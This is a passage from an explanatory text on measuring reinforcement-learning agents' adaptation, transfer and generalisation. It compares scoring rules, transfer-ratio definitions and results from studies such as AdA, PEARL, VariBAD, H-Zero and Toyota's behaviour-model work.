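A last-attempt score ignores all earlier attempts, so the agent can break things, try unlikely actions and end those attempts with nothing without lowering its score. A total or average counts every attempt, so an agent that loses points by exploring has to make up for them later. In the example, A beats C by 6 points on total return. If only the last three of the five attempts count, B scores 23, C scores 20 and A scores 18.

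The appropriate rule depends on who has to deal with the agent's mistakes. If a manufacturer can calibrate a robot in a workshop before delivery, a test with free exploration matches how the robot will be used. If the robot learns in a customer's kitchen, its early mistakes are part of its performance. Beck and colleagues note that free exploration also has a drawback, because the agent may waste the whole period if it takes a risk that goes badly. The return reflects only what the reward function measures, so a robot that breaks plates while looking for spoons may still score well.

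Recent work uses both rules. The AdA study scores only the last attempt. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) tests language-model agents on websites and simulated household tasks, giving them five attempts per task and reporting the success rate over all attempts. In its text-adventure benchmark, *EvoTest* divides the total score by the maximum possible over the whole session. Lou and colleagues' weights fall in between, since the first attempt in a series of five counts a fifth as much as the last.

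Counting the reward lost to exploration can also affect training. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman, 2023) studied agents trained to maximise total reward over a series of attempts, in tasks where exploring means giving up reward at first to earn more later. Exploring is still the best strategy under that objective, but leading methods got stuck on strategies that didn't explore. Norman's alternative learns one policy that only explores and another that only exploits, and it did significantly better on these tasks. A poor total can therefore mean that training failed to produce an agent that explores, even where exploring would have raised the total.

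### One session or several tests

Researchers can produce an adaptation curve in two ways. They can run a single session of, say, five attempts and plot the score of each one, as Li and colleagues do. Or they can run separate tests with one attempt, two attempts and so on, tell the agent each time how many it will get, and plot only the score of its last attempt in each test. The AdA study does this with 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 attempts.

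The two curves can differ for the same agent. In the earlier example of the room with two doors and an exit, suppose that only the last attempt counts. An agent that knows it has one attempt should leave and score 0.96. An agent that knows it has two should search on the first, scoring 0.9 on average, and then score 1 on the second. Separate tests therefore produce the curve 0.96, 1, an adaptation gain of 0.04, while the two-attempt session produces 0.9, 1, a gain of 0.10. The session's gain is larger because the agent uses its first attempt to search rather than to score well.

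On average, the difference disappears if the agent doesn't know its budget, because it can't then save its exploration for a longer test. An agent may also know its budget and ignore it. AdA receives the number of attempts as an input, but its first-attempt scores were almost identical whether it had one attempt or eight. The Adaptive Agents Team say this may be the best strategy for their tasks or a limitation of their training, which rewarded every attempt and gave less weight to later rewards.

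Separate tests measure more cleanly what an agent can do with a given number of attempts, but they require more attempts in total. AdA's six tests take 32 attempts per task, compared with 13 for one long session. A session is the better match for an agent that will keep working in the same place. However, the scores within a session are not independent, because a lucky discovery on the second attempt improves every later one.

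### Comparison with learning from scratch

To measure what an agent gained from its earlier training, researchers also need a from-scratch baseline, which is an agent that learns in the test context without any earlier training. Suppose the baseline agent scores 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the five attempts, for a total of 15.

Jumpstart is the pretrained agent's first score minus this baseline's first score. It is 6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. As Taylor and Stone point out, it measures only what the agent learned before the test, not how much it learns in the test context. The adaptation gain compares an agent with its own earlier performance, so it needs no baseline.

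Some papers measure jumpstart without subtracting an untrained agent's score. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (Azran, Danesh and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the pretrained agent's score before it trains in the test contexts, which is its zero-shot score. Leaving out the subtraction makes little difference where an untrained agent earns almost nothing, but it would matter a great deal in a game such as Heist, where random button presses complete about a third of the levels.

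Papers define "transfer ratio" much less consistently. Taylor and Stone first describe it as the total reward with transfer divided by the total without, but their formula divides the difference between the totals by the total without transfer. Azran and colleagues use that formula. Müller-Brockhausen, Preuss and Plaat (2021), in *Procedural Content Generation*, describe it as only the difference between the totals, and Zhu and colleagues use the ratio between the final performances with and without transfer. These definitions give the following results for agent B and the baseline above.

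| Source | Calculation | Result for B | Result if earlier training made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Stone, description | 30 / 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Taylor and Stone, formula; Azran and colleagues | (30 − 15) / 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues | 30 − 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 8 / 8 | 1 | 1 |

A transfer ratio of 1 can mean that earlier training doubled the total return or that it had no effect on the final score, so readers need the formula to interpret it.

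Even the most common formula has problems. Adding a constant to all rewards changes the ratio, although multiplying them by a constant doesn't. If the game gave every agent 3 extra points per attempt, the totals would be 45 and 30, and B's ratio would drop from 1 to 0.5 although neither agent had changed. The ratio also depends on the length of the test. If both agents went on scoring 8 until the fiftieth attempt, the totals would be 390 and 375, for a ratio of 0.04. Taylor and Stone therefore recommend the ratio for tasks with a fixed duration, or where both agents reach the same final performance. If the baseline never scores, the ratio is infinite, as it was in one of Azran and colleagues' experiments.

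The measures can also disagree in practice. In one of these experiments, which used a small grid where the destination changed, the agent with the highest score before any training in the test contexts benefited least from its earlier training over the whole test. This agent, the simplest, received only a description of the context and initially scored 0.28. Three versions that also earned rewards for intermediate steps scored between 0.05 and 0.07. After further training, the simplest agent had a transfer ratio of −0.11, meaning that it earned less in total than the same kind of agent starting from scratch. The other three had ratios between 0.07 and 0.13. Each ratio uses that version's own from-scratch baseline, so a low ratio may partly reflect a strong baseline.

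Azran and colleagues calculate the time to every threshold and take the area under the resulting curve, which avoids an arbitrary choice of threshold but gives a number that is hard to picture. Taylor and Stone recommend reporting several measures together, since a method may do better on some and worse on others. Of the 270 papers that Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues examined, 146 reported an improvement in time to threshold, 135 in jumpstart, 123 in total reward and 85 in final performance. More than half reported improvements in at least two of these measures, but only 27 did in all four.

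### Whether to charge for earlier training

A pretrained agent's adaptation curve starts at time zero, although the agent may already have trained for millions of steps in source environments. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, call this the weak transfer setting, where the comparison ignores that earlier training. In the strong transfer setting, the comparison includes it. One way to do this is to shift the pretrained agent's curve to the right by the length of the earlier training.

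For example, suppose an agent needs 100,000 steps to reach a threshold from scratch. A second agent trains for 300,000 steps in other environments and then needs only 20,000. The second agent is 80,000 steps faster under weak transfer but 220,000 steps slower under strong transfer.

The case for counting earlier training time in the score is strongest when somebody designed that training for the test task. A teacher who sets an agent a sequence of easier tasks wants it to master the hard one sooner, and the sequence has failed if direct training would have been quicker. The case for leaving that time out is that the agent may already exist, or that the earlier experience may be much cheaper than experience on the test task. A million steps in simulation, for example, may cost less than an hour with a real robot. Taylor and Stone consider it more appropriate to count the time when a person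 chooses the source task. They found that most of the methods they surveyed relied on a person to make this choice but ignored the time spent on the source task.

Whether earlier training is worthwhile can depend on how often the agent will need to adapt. Beck and colleagues observe that meta-reinforcement learning needs more data than ordinary training but needs it only once. In the example, earlier training takes 300,000 steps and saves 80,000 in each new context, so by the fourth context it has saved more steps than it took.

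One comparison in the AdA study counts earlier training. The researchers trained one agent for 25 billion steps, used it to teach an identical new agent, and counted the experience of both. The student still scored much higher than the teacher did when it simply trained for longer. This is stronger evidence for the teaching method than a curve that leaves out the teacher's training.

### Units of experience

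The horizontal axis of the curve needs a unit, and each choice favours different agents. Attempts are easy to count but vary in length. Counting time steps corrects for that but leaves out how much computation the agent does between actions. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games for AI agents, bases its score on the number of actions. Narvekar and colleagues list processor time and elapsed time as further options.

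Counting gradient updates can be especially misleading, because an agent that adapts "in one gradient step" may need many attempts to estimate that step. Beck and colleagues note that researchers often collect several attempts per update to reduce noise. A single demonstration can show an agent a solution that it might not find in a hundred attempts of its own. Zhu and colleagues suggest reporting the amount and quality of such outside knowledge separately.

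Changing the unit used to measure training can reverse a conclusion. When the Adaptive Agents Team gave networks of different sizes the same number of training steps, larger ones did better. When they gave them the same total computation, performance peaked at about 57 million parameters in the main part of the network and then fell, because the largest network could train for only 5 billion steps, compared with 97 billion for the smallest. When they counted only the computation for updating the network, not for acting, larger networks again did better.

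### Ceilings and normalisation

An agent that starts near the maximum score has little room to improve. In the example, A could gain at most 4 points, while C could gain 9. One correction is to divide each agent's gain by the most it could have gained, which gives 0 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.78 for C. An agent that went from 9 to 10 would score 1. However, the correction is unreliable near the maximum. If an agent starts at 9.5, a random fluctuation of half a point can change its corrected score from 0 to 1.

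Averaging over several tasks raises another problem, because one game may award hundreds of points and another fewer than ten. Lou and colleagues compared their method with EvoTest on three text adventures. Their method led by about 17 points on average, but one game, Detective, accounted for 93% of that lead. On W-AUC, which divides by each game's maximum, Detective still accounted for 74% of the lead. Dividing by the maximum puts tasks on the same scale, but some remain easier to improve on than others.

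The highest possible return is often unknown, so researchers may divide by the return of an expert or of an agent trained further on the test tasks. The AdA study uses a further-trained agent and divides by the best last-attempt return it achieved on each task when given up to 13 attempts. Because this return only estimates the maximum, a tested agent can score above 1 by being lucky or by being better than the reference agent. If the reference agent is weak on a task, the scores of all other agents on that task are inflated.

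The study's comparison with human players shows how much the choice can matter. One graph divides the scores of AdA and the humans by the same reference values. Another divides each group's scores by that group's own maximum, because the humans had reported lag in the controls that may have held them back. The second graph shows how quickly each group approached its own best, but not which group played better.

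The bottom of the scale needs as much care as the top. Dividing by a maximum leaves zero at a return of zero, even where an agent can earn points by acting at random. A common remedy is to subtract the random agent's score from both the tested agent's score and the reference score before dividing:

normalised score = (agent − random) / (reference − random)

With a random score of 32% and a reference score of 100%, an agent that completes 66% of levels gets 0.5, and one that completes 32% gets 0.

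## What have experiments found at different amounts of test experience?

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI turned three *Sonic the Hedgehog* video games into a benchmark for transfer, in which an agent could practise for a million time steps on each test level. Later studies have allowed anything from one short attempt to half an hour of further training. Several scored the same agents at more than one point, which shows whether the agent that does best at first is still the best after some practice.

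### The Sonic benchmark

In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) set aside 11 of 58 levels for testing. Most objects and textures in the test levels also appeared in the training levels, but the layouts were new. An attempt ended when the character finished the level, lost a life or reached 4,500 steps (about five minutes). The agent could earn up to 9,000 points for distance and up to 1,000 for speed.

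Designers could train an agent on the other 47 levels as much as they liked. The agent then played each test level for a million steps, which is about 18 hours of game time and allows at least 222 attempts. Its score was the average return over all those attempts, so early failures counted. The researchers wanted a test that was easier than zero-shot transfer but harder than one with unlimited practice.

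They ran two standard algorithms, PPO and Rainbow (an improved deep Q-network), both from scratch and after pretraining on the training levels. The results below are averages over the 11 test levels and three training runs.

| Agent | Average over the million steps | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, from scratch | 1,489 | 1,755 |
| PPO, pretrained | 3,128 | 3,926 |
| Rainbow, from scratch | 2,749 | 3,706 |
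| Rainbow, pretrained | 2,969 | 3,704 |

Pretraining more than doubled PPO's average and final scores. It raised Rainbow's average score by 220 points but made no difference to its final score, so at most it helped Rainbow reach the same level sooner. Even that is uncertain, because the margins of error on Rainbow's two averages were 102 and 170 points.

The two measures could also lead to different conclusions about a single level. On one level of Star Light Zone, pretrained PPO averaged 1,445 points and PPO from scratch averaged 2,134, so pretraining seems to have hurt performance. By the end, the pretrained agent scored 2,637 and the agent trained from scratch scored 2,519, a difference too small to tell them apart with three runs each.

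Nichol and colleagues also tested PPO at several stages of its pretraining, before and after practice on the test levels. The zero-shot scores hardly rose after the first few million steps of pretraining, but the scores after practice kept improving until about 50 million. A researcher who relied on the zero-shot scores would have stopped pretraining far too early for an agent that was going to practise.

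Four people also took the test. They played the training levels for two hours, then each test level for an hour. They averaged 7,438 points, more than twice the best agent's score, with about an eighteenth of the agent's game time.

The benchmark mainly influenced zero-shot testing. Cobbe and colleagues describe it as the most direct inspiration for CoinRun, but neither CoinRun nor Procgen kept the practice period. Research on few-shot testing continued mainly in meta-reinforcement learning, where agents got much less test experience.

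### AdA, from one attempt to thirteen

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports the largest of these experiments, on an agent called AdA. Each task in its simulated 3D world combines a layout, a goal and a set of rules about objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a new object take their place. A task can hide some or all of its rules, so the agent may have to discover them by trying things out. The agent earns a reward only while the goal is satisfied.

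The main single-player agent had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. The Adaptive Agents Team then tested it on 1,000 new tasks from the same distribution, giving it between 1 and 13 attempts at each. Training never included more than six attempts in a row, so the tests with 8 and 13 attempts also measured whether the agent could keep adapting over more attempts than it had trained with. Thirteen attempts take about two to nine minutes of play. Scores are for the last attempt, relative to the further-trained reference agent.

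AdA's score rose with more attempts on over 80% of the tasks. The second attempt brought a particularly large improvement, and later attempts also helped. AdA did as well on its first attempt as an agent trained only on single attempts, even though Kirk and colleagues had warned that training an agent to improve over several attempts could make its first attempt worse. One likely reason is that even a single attempt at these tasks often requires some experimenting, so doing well on the first attempt and improving over several take overlapping skills.

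AdA improved with more attempts in a task where combining the wrong pair of objects leads to a dead end. With one or two attempts, it tried different combinations and sometimes found the solution. With eight, it collected the right objects efficiently on the last attempt and scored close to the version trained further on the test tasks.

People and AdA both attempted another 30 tasks, which the team had designed by hand. Each group's median score rose with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as the human players, especially early on. The similar rate of improvement is the stronger finding, because the players experienced lag that makes their scores hard to interpret. The results also varied by task in ways the medians don't show. Only humans could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in AdA's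 training. AdA solved some tasks that humans couldn't, probably because the controls were too demanding for them.

A separate agent trained partly on two-player tasks improved with more attempts on almost 90% of new ones. On 216 tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies of this agent scored far higher than one copy with a partner that acted at random. The advantage was large on both the first attempt and later ones.

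The Adaptive Agents Team also changed parts of the design to find out what mattered:

- **Memory:** A plain recurrent network did not adapt in these tasks. Adding attention, which lets the network look up stored earlier steps, recovered most of the performance of AdA's transformer.
- **Choice of training tasks:** Two methods of selecting tasks of suitable difficulty improved both first-attempt and later scores over random selection. The better of the two had its clearest lead when agents had many attempts.
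- **Size:** The advantage of larger networks, at equal training steps, grew with the number of attempts. Longer memories had a similar effect.

The team trained each variant only once, which they justify by the low variation they saw between runs of AdA. That low variation makes large differences, such as the failure of the plain recurrent network, fairly convincing. The evidence for small differences is weaker, particularly if some variants train less reliably than AdA. The settings also changed between experiments, and the team warn against comparing scores across them.

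AdA dates from 2023, but *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) still describes it as the state of the art in its field. Grigsby and colleagues call it a rare large-scale exception in a field that mostly studies toy problems.

### Meta-learners, attempt by attempt

AdA's variants differ in size and training but adapt in broadly the same way. Other meta-learners use quite different methods, and this can change which of them looks best on a given attempt.

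Two of these methods explicitly estimate which context the agent is in. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) uses a recurrent network to turn everything that has happened so far into a probability distribution over possible contexts. It updates this distribution at every time step and gives the whole distribution to the policy as an input. PEARL, introduced in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), instead uses posterior sampling: it samples one possible context from its distribution, acts on that guess for an entire attempt, then updates the distribution and samples again.

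In the room with two doors, an agent that updates at every step averages 0.9 on the first attempt, while one that sticks to a single guess averages −0.5, no better than the agent that always chose the left door. By the second attempt, the first two agents have enough information to locate the reward, and each earns 1.

Zintgraf and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal and attempts of 15 steps. From the second attempt onward, the best possible strategy for an agent that isn't told the goal did as well as an agent that knows it. VariBAD, averaged over 20 training runs, reached that level on the third attempt, while idealised posterior sampling needed six attempts.

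They then compared five methods on simulated walking and running robots, with five training runs and five test attempts each. The robots had to run in an unknown direction, run at an unknown speed, or walk with altered physical properties. Only VariBAD and RL² adapted during the first attempt, and VariBAD performed almost as well as an agent that was told the task. PEARL did poorly at first but performed well from the third attempt. E-MAML and ProMP, two relatives of MAML, also did poorly on the first attempt and needed much more experience.

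Rakelly and colleagues found a different ranking when they scored each agent only after it had made two attempts in the test context. Over three training runs, PEARL beat RL², MAML and ProMP on all six of their robot tests, and its final performance was 50–100% higher on five of them. This is compatible with the results of Zintgraf and colleagues, because scoring in PEARL's own study starts at about the point where PEARL becomes competitive. Someone who read only one of the studies could easily draw the wrong conclusion about how the methods perform on the other's test.

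PEARL's later lead may not come entirely from better adaptation. PEARL slightly outperformed even the agent that was told the task, which it could not have done just by working out the task. Zintgraf and colleagues think this is probably because PEARL learns with soft actor-critic, while that agent learned with PPO.

Some of these tests also involve no unseen contexts. A test in which the agent must run either forward or backward has only two contexts, and the agent has trained on both. Working out which one it faces is a form of adaptation, but not transfer to a new environment. The speed test is stricter. In Rakelly and colleagues' version, the agent trains on 100 target speeds and is tested on 30 others.

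Hoppmann and Scholz use published graphs to compare plain MAML with VariBAD and RL². On the speed test, where returns closer to zero are better, MAML averaged about −150, while VariBAD and RL² averaged about −25 from the first attempt. Hoppmann and Scholz think MAML reached a lower level of performance rather than improving more slowly. On some tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems, MAML did better than VariBAD, succeeding almost every time while VariBAD's success rate varied between 50% and 80%.

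These figures are only approximate, because the survey gives MAML's return at speeds outside the training range as −500 in one passage and as no better than −400 in another. The survey still supports the conclusion that a ranking from one set of tasks may not hold on another, even at the same number of attempts.

More recently, Grigsby and colleagues compared two ways of adapting within a single trained system, MetaBFM. In one mode, it behaves like an ordinary meta-reinforcement learning agent. In the other, it uses the rewards it receives to estimate the weights z, as in zero-shot reinforcement learning, and acts on that estimate. They trained it to control 10,000 variations of a simulated walking body, with two attempts at a time and a reward only for walking forward.

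On unseen bodies, the ordinary mode was better at walking forward than MetaBFM's estimating mode. When the reward was for walking backward, crouching or walking in a crouch, a standard meta-reinforcement learning agent did not respond to it, but the estimating mode did and kept improving well beyond the two attempts it had trained with. In a navigation task with hidden wind, the estimating mode had trained on three attempts and was still improving after 20 when the goal lay in an unfamiliar direction. A test that stopped at the training length would have missed much of this improvement. Neither mode succeeded on five unseen Meta-World tasks, so the advantage with new rewards did not extend to entirely new manipulation skills.

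### New robot bodies

In robotics, the few-shot stage is often further training, which takes far more experience than AdA's thirteen attempts. In *H-Zero*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) pretrained a walking policy on several humanoid robots in simulation and transferred it to robots it had never controlled. For each new robot, they compared using the policy unchanged, training it further, and training a new policy from scratch.

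The table shows the average return, with the number of training epochs on the new robot in brackets. An epoch is one round of collecting experience and updating the network. Adam, T1 and H1-2 are humanoids, and Aliengo is a four-legged robot standing upright.

| Robot | From scratch | Pretrained, no practice | Pretrained, some practice | Pretrained, more practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 52 (50,000) | 20 | 49 (1,000) | 52 (2,000) |
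| T1 | 49 (50,000) | 37 | 50 (500) | 52 (2,000) |
| H1-2 | 51 (50,000) | 31 | 45 (500) | 53 (5,000) |
| Aliengo | 53 (50,000) | 53 | 53 (500) | not tested |

On the three humanoids, the pretrained policy's zero-shot performance was clearly worse than that of a policy trained on the same robot. After at most 5,000 epochs of further training, it matched or slightly outperformed that policy. Zero-shot returns ranged from 20 to 53 across the four robots, but the highest returns after further training were all 52 or 53. Zero-shot return was therefore a poor predictor of how well the policy would eventually control a particular robot.

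The return also didn't fully reflect errors in forward speed. After 500 epochs on T1, the pretrained policy had a return of 50, about the same as the policy trained from scratch. But its forward speed was off by 13 cm per second on average, compared with 9 for the policy trained from scratch. With 2,000 epochs, the pretrained policy's error fell to 8.

The pretrained policy needs much less training, not counting the pretraining. But pretraining took 50,000 epochs in the main experiments, so it reduces total training only if several robots use the resulting policy. "Few-shot" is also used broadly here, since it covers up to 30 minutes of training in a fast simulator.

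Aliengo's perfect initial performance probably depended on which robots were in the pretraining set. With policies pretrained only on humanoids, Aliengo stayed up for at most 9% of an attempt. This rose to 70% or 99% when the set included another upright four-legged robot.

The same comparison shows how an average over new robots can mislead. Lin and colleagues report that adding one four-legged robot, the A1, to a training set of three humanoids raised the average time that unseen robots stayed up from 58% to 81% of an attempt. Almost all of this gain came from the other four-legged robots. The average over the eight unseen humanoids hardly changed (from 75% to 76%), and the figure for one of them, Adam, fell from 85% to 17%.

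Lin and colleagues also ran the policies on physical robots. Without practice, the pretrained policy could control several unseen robots moderately well, but it was jittery, drifted off course and became unstable at high speeds. Further training made it steadier. They judged this from recordings and reported no success rates, so most of the evidence comes from the simulation.

### Large behaviour models on real robots

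The most careful measurements on physical robots come from *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (LBM Team, Toyota Research Institute, 2025). The paper studies networks that learn many manipulation tasks by imitating human demonstrations, so "test experience" here means demonstrations of the new task, and the robot does not learn from its own attempts. The team pretrained its models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and compared them with policies trained from scratch on a single task.

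The team took unusual care to keep the comparison fair. They tested every policy on each starting arrangement of objects, in random order, and the person running the test did not know which policy was in control. That person recreated the arrangement by matching the camera picture to a reference image. The team ran 50 attempts for each task, policy and condition on real robots, and usually 200 in simulation. For a policy that succeeds half the time, 50 attempts leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the real-robot tests could reliably detect only large differences on a single task.

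On tasks in its pretraining data, the general model did about as well overall as the single-task policies in simulation, but worse on real robots under normal conditions. After fine-tuning (further training on each task), it beat the single-task policies overall both in simulation and on real robots. Its advantage was clearest when the team changed the test conditions. In simulation, the fine-tuned model was significantly better on 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 under changed ones.

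The team discovered after the tests that they had scaled the pretraining data incorrectly, which they say may have lowered the general model's scores before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could also hurt performance. When the task was to turn a cup upside down in simulation, the fine-tuned model succeeded only 33.5% of the time, well below both the general model and the single-task policy. In 89 of 200 attempts, the robot never moved from its starting position.

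For tasks absent from pretraining, the team chose long, difficult jobs such as slicing an apple, installing a bicycle brake rotor and setting a breakfast table. They did not expect the general model to do these without demonstrations, so they compared only fine-tuned models with single-task policies. Because full success was rare, they also measured the share of intermediate steps the robot completed.

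In simulation, a pretrained model needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to match a policy trained from scratch. The team estimated this figure by interpolating between the amounts it tested. On the real breakfast table, a model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations outperformed a single-task policy trained on all of them. The single-task policy never finished setting the table. The 15% figure comes from one task, so it may not be typical of real-robot work.

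The team then varied both the amount of pretraining and the number of demonstrations, using five unseen tasks in simulation. With 15% of the demonstrations, performance rose with every increase in pretraining data, and all the differences were statistically significant. The team suggests that with many demonstrations, a model with less pretraining might be good enough. Their uncertainty estimates do not cover variation between training runs, so these results describe the particular networks they trained. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026) examines which kinds of data to combine when training these models.

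### When the zero-shot ranking held

Agents that adapted in the same way but differed in size or training data mostly kept their initial ranking as they gained test experience. AdA's larger networks and better task selection helped on the first attempt and usually helped more on later ones. In the Toyota study's simulated tasks, the model pretrained with additional public data did better than the one without it, whether they had none, 15% or 50% of the demonstrations of the new task. The Sonic results show that even among such agents, those with nearly equal zero-shot scores can differ considerably after practice.

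The clearest reversal was between RL² and PEARL. RL² did better on the first attempt because it could adapt during the attempt, while PEARL could adapt only afterwards. By the third attempt, this delay no longer held PEARL back, and it did better than RL². Its stronger underlying algorithm may have helped.

H-Zero compared a pretrained policy that had not yet trained on the new robot with a from-scratch policy that had already trained on it for 50,000 epochs. The pretrained policy started behind and then caught up. This comparison measures how much practice pretraining can replace, but it does not establish another reversal. To test whether the ranking changes with experience, researchers would have to score both policies after the same number of epochs on the new robot, including the early ones, when a policy trained from scratch has barely begun to learn.

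## What can a training learning curve say about test performance?

A learning curve plots an agent's score against its amount of training. Training programs usually log one automatically, so it is the easiest evidence to get about an agent, and it can show when learning has stalled. But the logged score can differ from what the finished policy would score on the same training levels, and a good score on those levels doesn't guarantee a good score on new ones.

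### How a training log is made

An algorithm such as PPO typically runs many copies of a game at once. The current policy plays in all of them for a few hundred steps. The algorithm then updates the policy, and the new version continues playing. The program records the return of each finished attempt and regularly logs the average of the most recent returns, for example the last 100.

Training attempts include exploratory actions. PPO draws each action at random from the policy's probabilities, while a deep Q-network usually takes its preferred action but sometimes takes a random one. Suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps and the agent's preferred actions are never fatal. If it replaces 10% of them with random actions, and 1% of random actions are fatal, it survives about 90% of its training attempts but would survive every test attempt without random actions.

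For PPO, the effect can be positive or negative. Keshari scored the same trained agents under two rules, sampling actions from the policy's probabilities or always taking the most probable action ("greedy"). The table shows returns on held-out levels for five of the eight Procgen games after 8 million training steps, averaged over six training runs.

| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Greedy actions |
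|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, the same network scored about half as much as random play under the greedy rule and five times as much as random play under the other. A likely reason is that a greedy agent can repeat the same mistake until the attempt ends, like the agent that always chose the left door. Keshari also considered that several of Procgen's 15 actions have identical effects, so a policy might split its probability among them, and the greedy rule could then pick a different action with a lower probability than their total. But when Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing, the agents still scored below random play in Miner and Heist. This makes the second explanation less likely but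 doesn't rule it out, because the grouping of actions was imperfect.

The logged average also mixes several versions of the policy. If the expected return rises steadily from 4 to 6 over the last 100 attempts, the logged average will be about 5, although the newest version has an expected return of 6. When performance is falling, the logged average overestimates the newest version's expected return.

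Keshari examined the code of 12 Procgen projects, 11 of which tested agents on held-out levels. Six of these reported running averages recorded during training as their test scores. They measured training scores the same way, so their training and test scores are comparable, but neither measures the final policy's performance. Keshari did not measure how much this affected the results. In nine of the 11 projects, the test code sampled actions without an explicit choice of action-selection rule, so the researchers may not have considered how the rule affected their scores.

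A curriculum, which changes the training contexts as the agent improves, can hide progress altogether. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on automatically generated problems, such as sorting a list of numbers, and added a harder level whenever a model solved at least 90% of the problems at its hardest current level. Accuracy at the hardest level can therefore stay in the same range throughout training even as the model learns to sort longer lists. To measure progress, *RLVE* used a fixed set of 2,500 problems from 50 environments left out of training.

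Scores used to choose an agent's training environments can't also serve as its test scores. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) describe a "teacher" program that chooses a student agent's next training environment based on the student's scores in a set of evaluation environments. They measured zero-shot performance on a separate, fixed test set. In a spacecraft-landing game, several competing methods got worse midway through training.

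Finally, the average return over completed attempts can be biased early on because short attempts finish first. Suppose 64 copies of a game start together, and each starts a new level when an attempt ends. Half of the levels kill the agent after 50 steps, for a return of 0, and the agent completes the other half after 500 steps, for a return of 10. Its expected return is 5, but after 100 steps about 48 attempts have ended, all in failure, so the average is 0. In a maze where success ends the attempt early and failure means running out of time, the early average would be too high. This bias fades as the long attempts finish, but it can distort a brief evaluation. Keshari avoided it by counting the same number of attempts from each copy of the game.

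### Scoring saved checkpoints

To find out how well the policy performs at a given point in training, researchers need to test it separately:

1. Save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the network's weights, at regular intervals. The copy does no further learning.
2. Choose sampled or greedy actions, state the choice, and use it for both training and test contexts.
3. Draw contexts uniformly from the training set and from the test set, ignoring any curriculum. Use the same draws for every checkpoint and every agent.
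4. Run a fixed number of attempts in each context and wait for all of them to finish. In a zero-shot test, clear the agent's memory before each attempt.
5. Score a random policy on the same contexts.
6. Plot each checkpoint's training and test scores against the same horizontal axis, such as the number of training steps.

An agent is best tested with the action rule it will use in practice. Sampling actions measures the policy that PPO trained, while greedy actions are the natural choice for a deep Q-network. The number of test attempts varies widely. Keshari ran 384 per training run on each set of levels, while Cobbe and colleagues used 10,000 for each score in their CoinRun study. Scoring a random policy takes only minutes. Researchers should not use the test curve to pick the best checkpoint, because the test contexts would then have influenced the choice of agent.

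Scoring training and test contexts separately can reveal problems that don't show up in even an accurate training curve. In Heist, Keshari's agents averaged 4.42 on training levels and 2.88 on held-out levels after 8 million steps. Agents trained for 25 million steps averaged 6.94 and 3.00. The training score rose by more than half, while the held-out score stayed close to the 3.15 average for random play.

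Cobbe and colleagues produced a more extreme case with Procgen by training agents on a fixed sequence of levels. Each attempt began at the first level, and the agent moved to the next whenever it completed one. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, which the researchers call "an illusion of meaningful progress". Testing the agents on levels in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

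The method with the better training curve can do worse in the test. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on four small grid tasks with different background colours and tested them with a new colour. PPO was nearly perfect in training but did not reliably succeed in the test. Their method, which makes the agent explore before it starts each task, learned more slowly and reached a similar training score, but did significantly better in the test. On Procgen, however, the method made no significant difference in 11 of the 16 games.

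Test performance can also fall while training performance rises. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports this pattern in preliminary experiments with language-model agents in several domains. As reinforcement learning continued, the agents improved on tasks similar to those in training but got worse in environments they had not trained in.

A training curve is more informative about test performance when the supply of training levels is practically unlimited, because every attempt then takes place on a new level and the agent can't score well by memorising. Cobbe and colleagues consider such a curve a reasonable proxy for generalisation in CoinRun, but they warn that faster learning on unlimited levels doesn't always mean better generalisation from a limited set. For example, better-tuned training settings may speed up learning without helping the agent generalise.

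### The generalisation gap

For a policy π with expected return J, the generalisation gap is

gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_test(π)

Consider two agents, A and B, and a policy that acts at random.

| Policy | Training score | Test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 6.5 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| Random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Agent A has the best test score but also the largest gap between training and test scores. The random policy has the smallest gap because it learned nothing that could fail to transfer, so choosing the agent with the smallest gap would mean choosing the worst one.

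Kirk and colleagues nevertheless recommend reporting the gap alongside the test score, because benchmark tasks often differ greatly from the tasks people will eventually use an agent for. An agent with a small gap may be a safer choice in a new setting, since its performance has already proved less sensitive to a change of context. Suppose that moving from the test levels to real use lowers each agent's score by as much as moving from training to test did. A would then score 3.0 and B 5.1. The second drop may differ in size from the first, but B's more predictable performance may justify accepting a test score 0.2 lower than A's. Kirk and colleagues suggest using the gap to choose between agents with similar test scores, or when assurance about performance matters more than the highest expected score.

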